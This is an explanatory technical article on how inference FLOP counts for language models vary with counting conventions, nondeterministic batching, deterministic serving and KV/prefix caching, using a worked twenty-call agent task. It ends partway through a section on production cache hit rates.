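# Does an AI task have a fixed computing cost? How caching, speculative decoding, quantization and distillation change inference FLOPs

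## What is an inference FLOP count, and how is it made?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets the values of the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition. Computers store the numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. "FLOPs" is the plural, and "FLOP/s" means FLOPs per second. An inference FLOP count is the number of these operations used to produce an answer.

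Much of an inference FLOP count depends on the serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model for users, rather than on how hard the task is. A serving stack may reuse earlier results instead of computing them again (caching), guess upcoming output and discard the wrong guesses (speculative decoding), or store numbers in fewer bits (quantization). A developer may also train a small model on a large one's answers and serve the small one (distillation). These practices are common, and each can change the amount of arithmetic while leaving the answer the same or nearly so. How much of the count comes from the task matters to anyone who wants to limit the count.

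The argument for a cap on computation is that, if more computation means better work on hard problems, a cap would limit how far a system could take a dangerous task, or how many copies of it could work at once. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes as a way to improve quality that makes the output much longer. A cap in FLOPs also doesn't depend on how fast the hardware runs, whereas a limit in hours would favour whoever owned the fastest chips. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, counts FLOPs for this reason, and some of its tasks hold training to 239.1 million FLOPs per token. But that limit applies to training small models, and the benchmark prescribes one way of counting for every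 entrant, while public inference has no common method.

### One pass through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens to the list, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the list without using any other token. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

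One imaginary model will serve as the example throughout. It has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which are also the layer count and width of Meta's Llama 3 70B. It is dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter. (Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for them the formulas count only the active part.)

Almost all of a model's parameters are entries in matrices. To process a token, the model multiplies each entry by one number from the token's list and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this rule with a table of the FLOPs for each step. For the example model, the rule gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token.

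The rule is approximate. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers also holds parameters, but the software only looks up entries in it, so Kaplan and colleagues leave those parameters out of N. The model also performs many small operations outside the matrices, such as rescaling a list or applying a nonlinear function to each of its numbers. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on reading heart traces with a language model, explicitly excludes these operations, and most formulas also omit them with little loss of accuracy.

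Attention needs a second term. From each token's list, every layer makes three more: a query, a key and a value. (The 2N already covers the cost of making them.) To attend to one earlier token, the layer multiplies the query by that token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. This takes about 2 × width FLOPs. The result, after some rescaling, becomes the weight on that token's value, and adding the weighted value into a total takes another 2 × width. Over all layers:

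FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 4 × layers × width × (earlier tokens attended to)

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) derives the same expression for Llama 3 70B by adding up the matrix products in each layer. In the example model, the second term, for attention, is 2.6 million FLOPs for every earlier token, compared with 140 billion for the weights term. Attention adds 2 percent to the FLOPs for the next token when there are 1,000 earlier tokens, and 19 percent when there are 10,000. At a context of 39,000 tokens it adds 1.02 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, nearly three quarters of the weights term, and beyond about 53,000 tokens it exceeds the weights term.

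### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two phases, which *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) separates because they perform so differently. In the first, called prefill, the model can process the input tokens in parallel because they are all available at the start. In the second, called decode, it ordinarily produces one output token per forward pass, since each token depends on the one before it.

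Prefill and decode share a store of data called the KV cache. During prefill, each layer saves the keys and values of the input tokens there, and during decode it adds those of each new token. The model then only has to run the new token through its layers and read the stored keys and values. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each token it generated. Singh calculates that Llama 3 70B stores 327,680 bytes per token in 16-bit numbers, or nearly 13 gigabytes for 39,000 tokens.

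Reading a token and writing one take about the same arithmetic. *Reviser* (2026) calculates that one parallel pass over a text uses the same number of attention multiplications as decoding it token by token with a KV cache, provided no token attends to later ones. The weights term is also 2N per token in both cases. However, reading and writing take very different amounts of time.

### Why decode waits for memory

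A chip has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can multiply them. The H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, can perform 989.5 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers, and its memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Singh divides the first figure by the second to show that the chip can do about 295 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Work that does fewer than 295 FLOPs per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle. Engineers call such work memory-bound, and they call work limited by arithmetic speed compute-bound.

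Decode for a single user is memory-bound by a wide margin. Each pass fetches every weight, at two bytes apiece, and performs two FLOPs with it, or one FLOP per byte. The example model's weights fill 140 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 can hold, but if they did fit, fetching them would take 42 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token would take 0.14 milliseconds. Prefill is limited by arithmetic instead, because it uses each fetched weight once for every token in the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, the arithmetic would take 1.4 seconds, while fetching the weights would still take only 42 milliseconds.

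Servers narrow the gap by batching many users together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* puts the break-even for the weight matrices at 295 tokens per pass on the same chip. Batching helps less than this suggests because each user has a separate KV cache, and the chip must read all of them. For Llama 3 70B with 32 users in a batch, Singh calculates that cache traffic overtakes weight traffic once each user's context passes 13,400 tokens. Beyond that point, adding users increases the data to fetch almost in proportion to the arithmetic. Singh concludes from chip specifications, not measurements, that decode is memory-bound "everywhere that matters". Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different model on newer chips. It takes the duration of each phase to be either the arithmetic time or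 the data-movement time, whichever is longer, and finds that data movement dominates decode while arithmetic dominates prefill.

Engineers respond by doing more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic. Epoch AI describes a case in Kimi K2.6, an open model from China. The model stores its keys and values in compressed form and, during decode, computes attention directly on that form. This takes roughly four times as much attention arithmetic per token as ordinary attention of the same shape, but it is still worthwhile because the cache is so much smaller to read. Hardware trends have favored this trade for years. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips (for 64-bit numbers) grew 80-fold while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. So during decode, a cap on FLOPs would restrict the resource that engineers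 have in surplus.

### A task of twenty calls

Much of the computing now goes into agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code runner. A single question and answer is therefore a poor test of a cap. The example task has 20 calls to the model. The first prompt contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents. In each call the model writes 500 tokens, usually a request to a tool, and between calls the software adds 1,000 tokens of tool results. Each call sends the model the whole text so far.

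The second call therefore has 11,500 tokens of input, the third 13,000, and the twentieth 38,500. When the model has written its last 500 tokens the text stands at 39,000. Summed over all calls the input comes to 485,000 tokens. Only 29,000 of these are new, in the sense that they reach the model from outside for the first time: the 10,000 of the first prompt and 19 batches of 1,000 tokens. The rest is text that the model has already read or written. The output comes to 10,000 tokens. (The prefill pass already yields the first output token of each call, so strictly 499 more passes are enough for 500 tokens. The usual formulas charge for 500, and so does this example.)

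If the server starts every call from scratch, it passes 495,000 tokens through the weights. This takes 6.93 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 70 seconds of work for one H100 at its full rated speed. The output accounts for 2 percent of those FLOPs. But for a user served alone, again assuming the weights fit on one chip, fetching weights for the 10,000 decode passes would take about seven minutes, while the prefill arithmetic for all 20 calls would take just over one minute.

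### Four counts of one run

The figure of 6.93 × 10¹⁶ depends on what we count. People who count FLOPs make different choices, usually for sensible reasons, and mostly report them in appendices. Here is the example task counted under four conventions, with the same model, the same text and no caching between calls.

| Convention | FLOPs for the task |
|---|---|
| Weights only, a multiply-add as one operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |
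| Weights only, a multiply-add as two operations | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Weights and attention, each token attending only backwards | 8.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Weights and attention, each prompt token charged for the whole prompt | 10.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The largest figure is three times the smallest, and nothing about the run has changed.

The first rows differ by a factor of two because chips can perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, and some tools count the pair as one operation. Even a single tool can be inconsistent. The *FLOPs Tool* from Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for cars, counts two operations per multiply-add in convolutions, the main step in image models, but about one in the plain matrix layers that make up most of a language model. Its documentation notes the inconsistency. In work on language models, the usual count is two.

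Dropping the attention term made sense when texts were short. Kaplan and colleagues, who mostly trained with contexts of 1,024 tokens, left it out because it is small when the model's width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length. In the worked example of *How fast can an LLM go?*, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, attention adds 2 percent to the arithmetic of the matrices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also leaves the term out, and puts it at about 2 percent of the total in the first and main stage of that model's training. In the twenty-call task, attention adds 26 percent to the weights term because the prompts are ten to forty times longer. Leaving it out therefore undercounts the computing used by long-running agents, which a cap would most likely target.

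The last two rows differ in how they treat the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In a grid with a row and a column for each token of a prompt, the mask blanks out almost half the cells. *CWM* (2025), the report on a model for writing code, halves the attention FLOPs for this reason, and so does AMD's *Inference performance analysis in TraceLens*, the guide to a tool for studying inference on the company's chips. *LEAP-LLM* counts the full grid in prefill, as does a counting script that TeleAI-AI-Flow published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Kaplan and colleagues give an attention term of 2 × layers × context × width, half the usual coefficient, which follows if the average token attends to half the text. Which formula matches the hardware depends on the attention program, because some programs compute the whole grid and then discard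 the masked half, while others skip most of it.

The TeleAI-AI-Flow script also lets its user choose whether the final scoring against the vocabulary happens for all prompt tokens, only the last one or none, since serving programs differ here too. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, this choice would change the example's prefill count by about 1.5 percent. Padding can matter much more. A server that batches texts of unequal length may pad the short ones with blank tokens, and padding a 2,500-token prompt to 10,000 puts four times as many tokens through the weights. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which times an attention program for models of single cells, counts only the real tokens. That is right for measuring useful work, but it leaves out the computation the chip did on blank tokens.

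From here on, the running example counts only the weights term and treats each multiply-add as two operations. This keeps the arithmetic short and gives a starting figure of 6.93 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the task. It leaves out about a fifth of the full count with the mask applied, and a larger share in the late calls.

### Executed count and reference count

A deeper disagreement is whether to count work that the hardware repeats. It arose in training, where each forward pass is followed by a backward pass that works out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Engineers can store these, which takes memory, or recompute them, which takes more arithmetic. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) therefore distinguishes model FLOPs, the operations that one forward and one backward pass require regardless of implementation,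 from hardware FLOPs, the operations that the chips actually perform, including any recomputation.

The difference between them depends on the engineering. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so recomputing everything with one extra forward pass raises the total from three units to four, an increase of a third. The same paper proposes recomputing only the steps that take much memory and little arithmetic. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it calculates that this adds 2.7 percent to the FLOPs and saves 70 percent of the memory for intermediate results. In a timing test on one layer of a smaller model, full recomputation lengthened the step by 39 percent and selective recomputation by 7 percent.

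Extra arithmetic can even make a program faster. *FlashAttention* (2022) presented a way to compute attention in small blocks that fit in fast on-chip memory. In the backward pass, the method recomputes intermediate values instead of fetching a large grid of them from main memory. It performs more FLOPs than the standard method but finishes much sooner because it reads and writes main memory far less.

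Whether to count such recomputed values is still a matter of choice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes them. Beam's developers wanted to measure how well their software used the chips, and repeated work should not improve that measure. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation in attention that appeared two months earlier, includes the attention scores that the backward pass computes again, which suits a comparison of how much computation different attention methods require.

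The same distinction applies to inference. The **executed count** is the number of operations the hardware performed in a given run, including repeated and discarded work. The **reference count** is the number a fixed formula gives for a model and a text, regardless of what the hardware did.

In training, recomputation during the backward pass can only raise hardware FLOPs above model FLOPs. Inference has no backward pass, so it has no such recomputation, but other things still separate the two counts, such as padding and the masked half of the attention grid. In inference, the executed count can also fall below the reference count, when the server already holds results whose computation the formula counts.

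A reference count is definite only once someone has chosen a formula and decided which text to count. The formula could be any of the four conventions above. For the twenty-call task, the text could be the 495,000 tokens that pass through the successive calls or the 39,000 tokens of the finished transcript, and the first gives a count almost 13 times the second.

The executed count has no such ambiguity in principle, but it is hard to obtain. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) collected detailed records of AI workloads on two kinds of hardware. The records from Google's TPU chips include a figure for FLOPs. The standard records from GPUs, the kind of chip that NVIDIA and AMD sell, list each program that ran and how long it took, but not how many operations it performed. For GPU runs, the paper therefore estimates FLOPs from the model's architecture, using 2 FLOPs per active parameter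 outside the embedding table plus an attention term that ignores the causal mask. It divides this estimate by the measured time and calls the result "observed" FLOPs per second, although the FLOP figure is a reference count. An inspector who had only those GPU records could not recover the executed count.

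## When do two runs give the same output?

When someone claims that a technique changes the FLOPs "for the same output", "the same" can mean three things. The strictest standard is exactly the same tokens. A looser one is the same probability distribution, meaning that every possible text is equally likely to come from either system. Two runs can meet this standard and still differ in wording, because the software usually turns the model's scores into probabilities and picks each token at random according to them. The loosest standard is the same quality on a task, such as the same share of correct answers on a test, even if the two systems fail on different questions.

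The count depends on the standard used for "same output". If two runs of one model produce the same tokens from the same prompt, any given formula gives them the same reference count, and only the executed count can differ. If the runs share only an output distribution, their lengths, and therefore their reference counts, can differ, but the averages over many runs agree. Systems that share only a level of quality may have very different reference counts even on average.

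In theory, exact caching and speculative decoding preserve the model's output distribution. Exact caching reuses stored results, and speculative decoding accepts or replaces guessed tokens by a rule that provably preserves the target model's probabilities. Quantization and distillation alter or replace the model itself, so at most they can preserve the quality of its output. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, compared about 9,200 tokens from speculative decoding on a laptop with as many from ordinary decoding. A statistical test of how often each token appeared detected no difference (p = 0.976). The test ignores token order, so it is weaker evidence than the proof, but it does check whether the program follows the rule.

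Software can also take the most probable token every time, a setting called greedy decoding or temperature zero. This should leave only one possible output, so cached, speculative and ordinary runs should all produce the same tokens. On real hardware the outputs often differ, even between two ordinary runs.

### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, and the next number after 1 that it can represent is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 makes 1.0043, which is just over halfway from 1 to 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer starts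 with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 also gives 1. The two orders give different results even though each takes two additions.

In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers, though other sums still depend on the order. A forward pass contains many sums, most of them with thousands of terms. Chips split long sums among their processors and combine the parts, so the order of addition depends on how the sum is split.

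### How other people's requests change the sum

Many engineers used to blame differences between runs on a race, in which processors add their parts of a sum in whatever order they finish. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. A forward pass usually contains no additions that such a race could reorder, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The main cause is that the number of requests in a batch varies with the load on the server.

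*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processors. The kernel, the program that performs one step on the chip, adds the numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. When the row is alone, the kernel splits it to keep both processors busy, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). When the row arrives with three rows from other users, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. Both methods take three additions per row, and the other users' numbers never enter the sum.

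In He's experiment, a large Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The researchers then rewrote three operations (matrix multiplication, attention and a rescaling step) so that each always adds in the same order, whatever the batch. With these versions, called batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

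Batch size is only one of the things that vary. A server may also split a long prompt into chunks, or read part of it from a cache. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these variations on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs that both offer a deterministic mode. They compared the model's full list of scores for the next token, bit for bit, between pairs of runs that should have agreed. The results for vLLM, with one choice of attention kernel, show how many pairs matched:

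| Model and vLLM mode | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Text read in prefill or written in decode | Prefix cached or computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, standard | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |

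Two runs with different scores can still pick the same token, as long as it ranks first in both. But the last column shows that caching is not always exact. In standard mode, a run with a cached prefix matched a run without one bit for bit in only 3 of 14 cases. Speculative decoding has a similar problem, because the target model scores several tokens at once. On Chordiya's laptop, scoring the last tokens five at a time instead of one at a time shifted the scores by up to about 0.1, even without speculative decoding. That was enough to change which token ranked first when two were nearly tied.

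### One changed token

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change which word a model writes. Suppose a model using greedy decoding has to choose between "know" and "have". The score for "have" is 1, and the score for "know" is the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In one batch, the kernel adds the two small numbers first and the total rounds to 1.0078, so the model writes "know". In another batch, the kernel starts with 1, rounding removes each small number as it is added, and the two words tie at 1. SGLang breaks ties by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, so the model writes "have" if that token comes before "know" (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*).

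Real kernels often keep extra digits while they add, so a single sum is rarely this far off. But small errors pass through dozens of layers. Yuan and colleagues reported a real case with the same two words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent.

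When two runs differ in one token, every later token depends on that difference. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama 3.1 8B, then ran them again on a server that batched them as they arrived. In most cases hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, the two answers seldom matched again for more than a token or two.

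The texts may also differ in length, which changes the FLOPs. Suppose a flipped token in the first call of the twenty-call task leads the model to write 1,000 tokens instead of 500. Writing the extra 500 tokens takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Without caching, the model also has to read them in each of the 19 later calls, which brings the total increase to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 2 percent of the task. If the changed text leads the agent to make a twenty-first call, with 40,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, that call adds another 5.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 8 percent.

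Yuan and colleagues measured such differences in length by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, the length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the set-ups. By the 2N rule, generating 9,200 tokens takes such a model about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. For two models that answer without long reasoning, the average standard deviation was between 100 and 220 tokens. The set-ups differed in both hardware and batch size, so these results don't show how much length would vary on one provider's identical machines.

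Load alone can change final answers too. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems got a different answer when only the load on SGLang changed.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

Qin and colleagues call a serving system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random seed always get bit-for-bit identical scores at every output position that both reach. The model, hardware and software settings stay fixed, while the rest of the load may vary. Identical scores and random choices give identical tokens, so the definition covers random sampling as well as greedy decoding.

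Using more digits makes runs diverge less often, but even 32-bit arithmetic doesn't guarantee identical output. When Yuan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on another set of mathematics problems, its answers diverged on more than 90 percent of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit runs used twice as much memory and took twice as long.

Batch-invariant kernels can make two runs give the same output, but they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's first version made generation 61.5 percent slower, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode later that month. The new mode cut the average slowdown to 34 percent in tests of a small model on one GPU. The slowdown also affects every request in the batch. When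 Gond and colleagues added one request that needed determinism to ten that did not, SGLang's output fell to about 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 for the same 11 requests in standard mode.

Better kernels have since reduced the overhead. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. For attention during decode, one kernel handles each sequence on a single processor, and a second spreads a sequence over several processors when some would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek's engineers designed the second to add numbers in the same order as the first. The report calls the overhead "minimal" in general and "negligible" for decode, but gives no percentage in its description of the kernels.

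Xin and colleagues give measurements for two other models. They observe that many fast kernels already give the same bits in any batch, and that output varies because the software switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system chooses the kernels in advance for each type of workload. On four H100s it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. DeepSeek's description is therefore plausible, and slowdown is no longer a strong reason to accept varying output.

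Much of the demand for deterministic serving comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has generated. Training can become unstable if the training and serving software compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which these probabilities matched bit for bit. Deterministic serving also helps outsiders check a provider's claims by rerunning a request. However, the guarantee Zhao and colleagues give excludes changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. The Gemma results above show that a mode labelled batch-invariant can fail even on fixed equipment.

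Two methods make runs give the same output by doing more arithmetic. Gond and colleagues let the server decode in its usual fast way, then pass the new tokens through the model again in blocks of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If the second pass produces a different token, the server discards everything after the last match and resumes from there. The second pass nearly doubles the decode arithmetic for requests that need determinism. Discarded tokens add to that, and they made up at most 11 percent of tokens in the tests. But the second pass takes little extra time because it handles many tokens at once, as prefill does. When one of 11 requests needed determinism, the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

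Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant. Their system processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to 256 places with blank tokens. This wastes little computation on a full server. If the twenty-call task ran by itself, each of its 10,000 output tokens would share a pass with 255 blanks. Decode alone would take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the whole task 4.3 × 10¹⁷, about six times the reference count of 6.93 × 10¹⁶. On a full server the task would produce the same tokens, bit for bit, but its share of the executed FLOPs would be close to the reference count.

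## How much arithmetic does caching save?

A server that has already processed a piece of text can keep the results and skip that arithmetic the next time. In the twenty-call task, perfect reuse would cut the FLOPs executed from 6.93 × 10¹⁶ to about a thirteenth of that, without changing the model's output. Real servers often save much less, mainly because they can't keep every user's results for as long as the user might need them.

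### Why stored keys and values stay valid

In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens to the token's list of numbers, while the causal mask blocks information from later ones. The list that enters the second layer, and the key and value computed from it, therefore depend only on the text up to that token. The same is true of every layer above. Because later text can't change a key or value, the server can compute each one once and store it. It doesn't need to store the token's query, which the model uses only while processing that token.

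A KV cache ordinarily lasts for one call. Prefix caching keeps it so that later calls beginning with the same text can reuse it. Liu, Yu and Yang (2026) state in *When Fancy Eviction Fails* that a server can safely reuse a token's stored state if and only if all the text before that token is identical. For example, if two prompts begin "The cat sat" and "A cat sat", "cat" has the same first-layer key in both. That layer then adds information from "The" in one prompt and "A" in the other, so the keys and values for "cat" differ from the second layer on.

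### How the server finds a match

Servers compare texts in blocks because comparing them token by token would be slow. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how vLLM does this, with 16 tokens per block by default. For each full block, vLLM computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so each hash identifies the whole text up to that point. When a request comes in, vLLM looks up its blocks in order, reuses the cached results up to the first missing block, and computes the rest.

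Before the second call of the twenty-call task, the server has processed 10,500 tokens. These fill 656 blocks with four tokens left over, so the server recomputes those four along with the 1,000 new ones.

SGLang keeps track of stored text in a radix tree. Each branch holds a run of tokens, and each path from the root spells out the beginning of a text the server has seen. In a Tencent Cloud walkthrough, a single branch holds the whole first exchange: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's greeting and the reply. When a new conversation starts with the same system prompt, the server splits the branch after that prompt so that both conversations share the first part. When memory runs out, the server removes the branches that have gone unused the longest.

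GPU memory is the fastest place for a cache, but it fills up quickly. Caching the finished transcript of the twenty-call task takes nearly 13 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes in total, which must also hold the model's weights. Many servers therefore also use main memory and disks. LightLLM's *Multi-Level Cache Deployment Guide* describes a server that looks for the longest match in GPU memory, tries to extend it from main memory, and then goes to disk for the remainder. Liu and colleagues consider GPU caches of 24 to 120 gigabytes per copy of the model, and shared pools of up to 12 terabytes of main memory and disk.

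Even a large pool fills up, and the server must then evict something. Liu and colleagues replayed real traffic from two services through 14 eviction rules. None of the elaborate ones reliably beat dropping whatever had gone unused the longest. An ideal rule based on all future requests did much better, so part of the problem is that the server can't predict which users will return. Adding storage has diminishing returns. In *The KV Cache Working Set* (2026), which used 10,000 requests from a company's internal coding agent, the hit rate rose quickly with the first additions of storage and then levelled off.

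### The twenty-call task with and without caches

Without any KV cache, the first call would take 500 passes over a text that grows from 10,000 to 10,499 tokens, or 5.1 million token passes. All 20 calls would take 245 million.

| What the server keeps | Tokens passed through the weights | FLOPs | Arithmetic time on one H100 at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 245 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.6 hours |
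| A KV cache during each call | 495,000 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 70 seconds |
| A KV cache for the whole task | 39,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 seconds |

The largest count is more than 6,000 times the smallest for the same text, apart from the rounding differences described above. Nobody would run a commercial service without a KV cache, so realistic counts fall between those in the last two rows.

With perfect prefix caching, the server reads each of the 29,000 outside tokens once and writes 10,000 tokens. The cache supplies the other 456,000 of the 485,000 input tokens, a hit rate of 94 percent. Prefix caching saves no passes on output tokens, so their share of all token passes rises from 2 percent to 26 percent.

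The count could drop further, from 39,000 passes to 29,000, if an earlier task had used the same 10,000-token opening and the server reused the cached results. (Whether a cap should count that earlier work toward this task is a separate question, covered with the definitions of a cap.) System prompts are the most common shared openings. In one of the two services that Liu and colleagues studied, they made up 4.7 percent of the distinct blocks and 18.4 percent of all accesses. Wang and colleagues found that cache hits came mostly from the same user's earlier requests and very rarely from other users' requests.

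### What coding agents achieve

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of caching in agents. It contains usage logs from the researchers' own work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Between September 2025 and June 2026, 43 developers ran 4,265 sessions, which included 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. The models took in 54.9 billion input tokens and produced 187 million output tokens. According to the providers' usage figures, 95.7 percent of the input came from a cache. The median call had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 input tokens for the server to process and 214 output tokens.

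Even with a hit rate of 95.7 percent, the servers prefilled 5.3 times as many tokens as they would have with a cache that never evicted anything. The factor was 8.1 for Claude Code and 3.9 for Codex. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much input was new by taking the growth of the text from each call to the next and subtracting what the model had written. That left 430 million new tokens, whereas the servers prefilled 2.27 billion. A perfect cache would have had a hit rate of about 99 percent, missing only 1 percent of the input instead of 4 percent. When the tokens the models wrote are also counted, the servers ran about four times as many tokens through the models as necessary.

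Most of the large misses followed a pause by the user. The hit rate was 97.5 percent when a tool result triggered the next call and 84.4 percent when a person did. Low hit rates began to appear once the gap exceeded five minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed. In one session, a ten-minute pause before the 28th call forced the server to prefill most of the conversation again. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache through every such pause would have avoided up to 1.07 billion tokens of prefill, or 46 percent of the total.

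They also simulated how prefill would change with the timeout, which is how long a server keeps an unused cache. The simulation counts a call as a complete miss if the pause before it was longer than the timeout, and as a complete hit otherwise.

| Timeout | Hit rate | Tokens prefilled, as a multiple of the new tokens | Cache held for waiting sessions, as a multiple of the cache in active use |
|---|---|---|---|
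| 1 minute | 85.4% | 18.9 | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 1.8 | 5.07 |

An operator who kept caches for an hour instead of a minute would cut prefill about tenfold, with the same models doing the same work. This would take seven times as much storage for waiting sessions.

Servers also recompute some text even when there is no pause between calls. A model produces keys and values for its output as it writes, and the server could keep these for the next call. Zhu and colleagues infer from the token counts that GPT-5.4 mostly reused them, whereas GPT-5.5 and the Claude models mostly put the output through prefill again. They suspect that repeating prefill is simpler when separate machines handle prefill and decode, because the decode machines then never have to send anything back to storage. Repeating it in the twenty-call task would add 9,500 token passes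 to the 39,000, an increase of 24 percent.

The developers were researchers logging their own work, so other developers' pauses and habits may differ. The hit rates come from the providers' reports of which tokens they treated as cached, and outsiders can't check those reports against what the chips computed.

### Hit rates in other services

In records from other services, cache hit rates range from 27 percent to almost 99 percent. Some of these are rates that a server achieved, while others are rates that would be possible for the same text if the cache had unlimited room.

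The highest hit rates come from coding agents. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the AgentX benchmark from logs of real coding work, with a median of 43 turns per session. vLLM's developers put the benchmark's theoretical hit rate above 96 percent. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, used logs in which an agent made an average of 157 calls per task. The text averaged 32,700 tokens and each call added only 429, so the hit rate could reach 98.7 percent.

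Older figures are much lower. Wang and colleagues used data from December 2024 and February 2025 to calculate how much an unlimited cache could have reused in two services at Alibaba's cloud business. DeepSeek published the rate it achieved over a single day, from 27 to 28 February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Of 608 billion input tokens from DeepSeek's website, app and programming interface, 342 billion came from a cache on disk. The models also wrote 168 billion tokens, so caching cut the number of tokens they had to process by 44 percent.

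*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest set of measurements, covering more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 applications. The highest rate is for Deep Research, an agent that answers a question by running a long series of searches.

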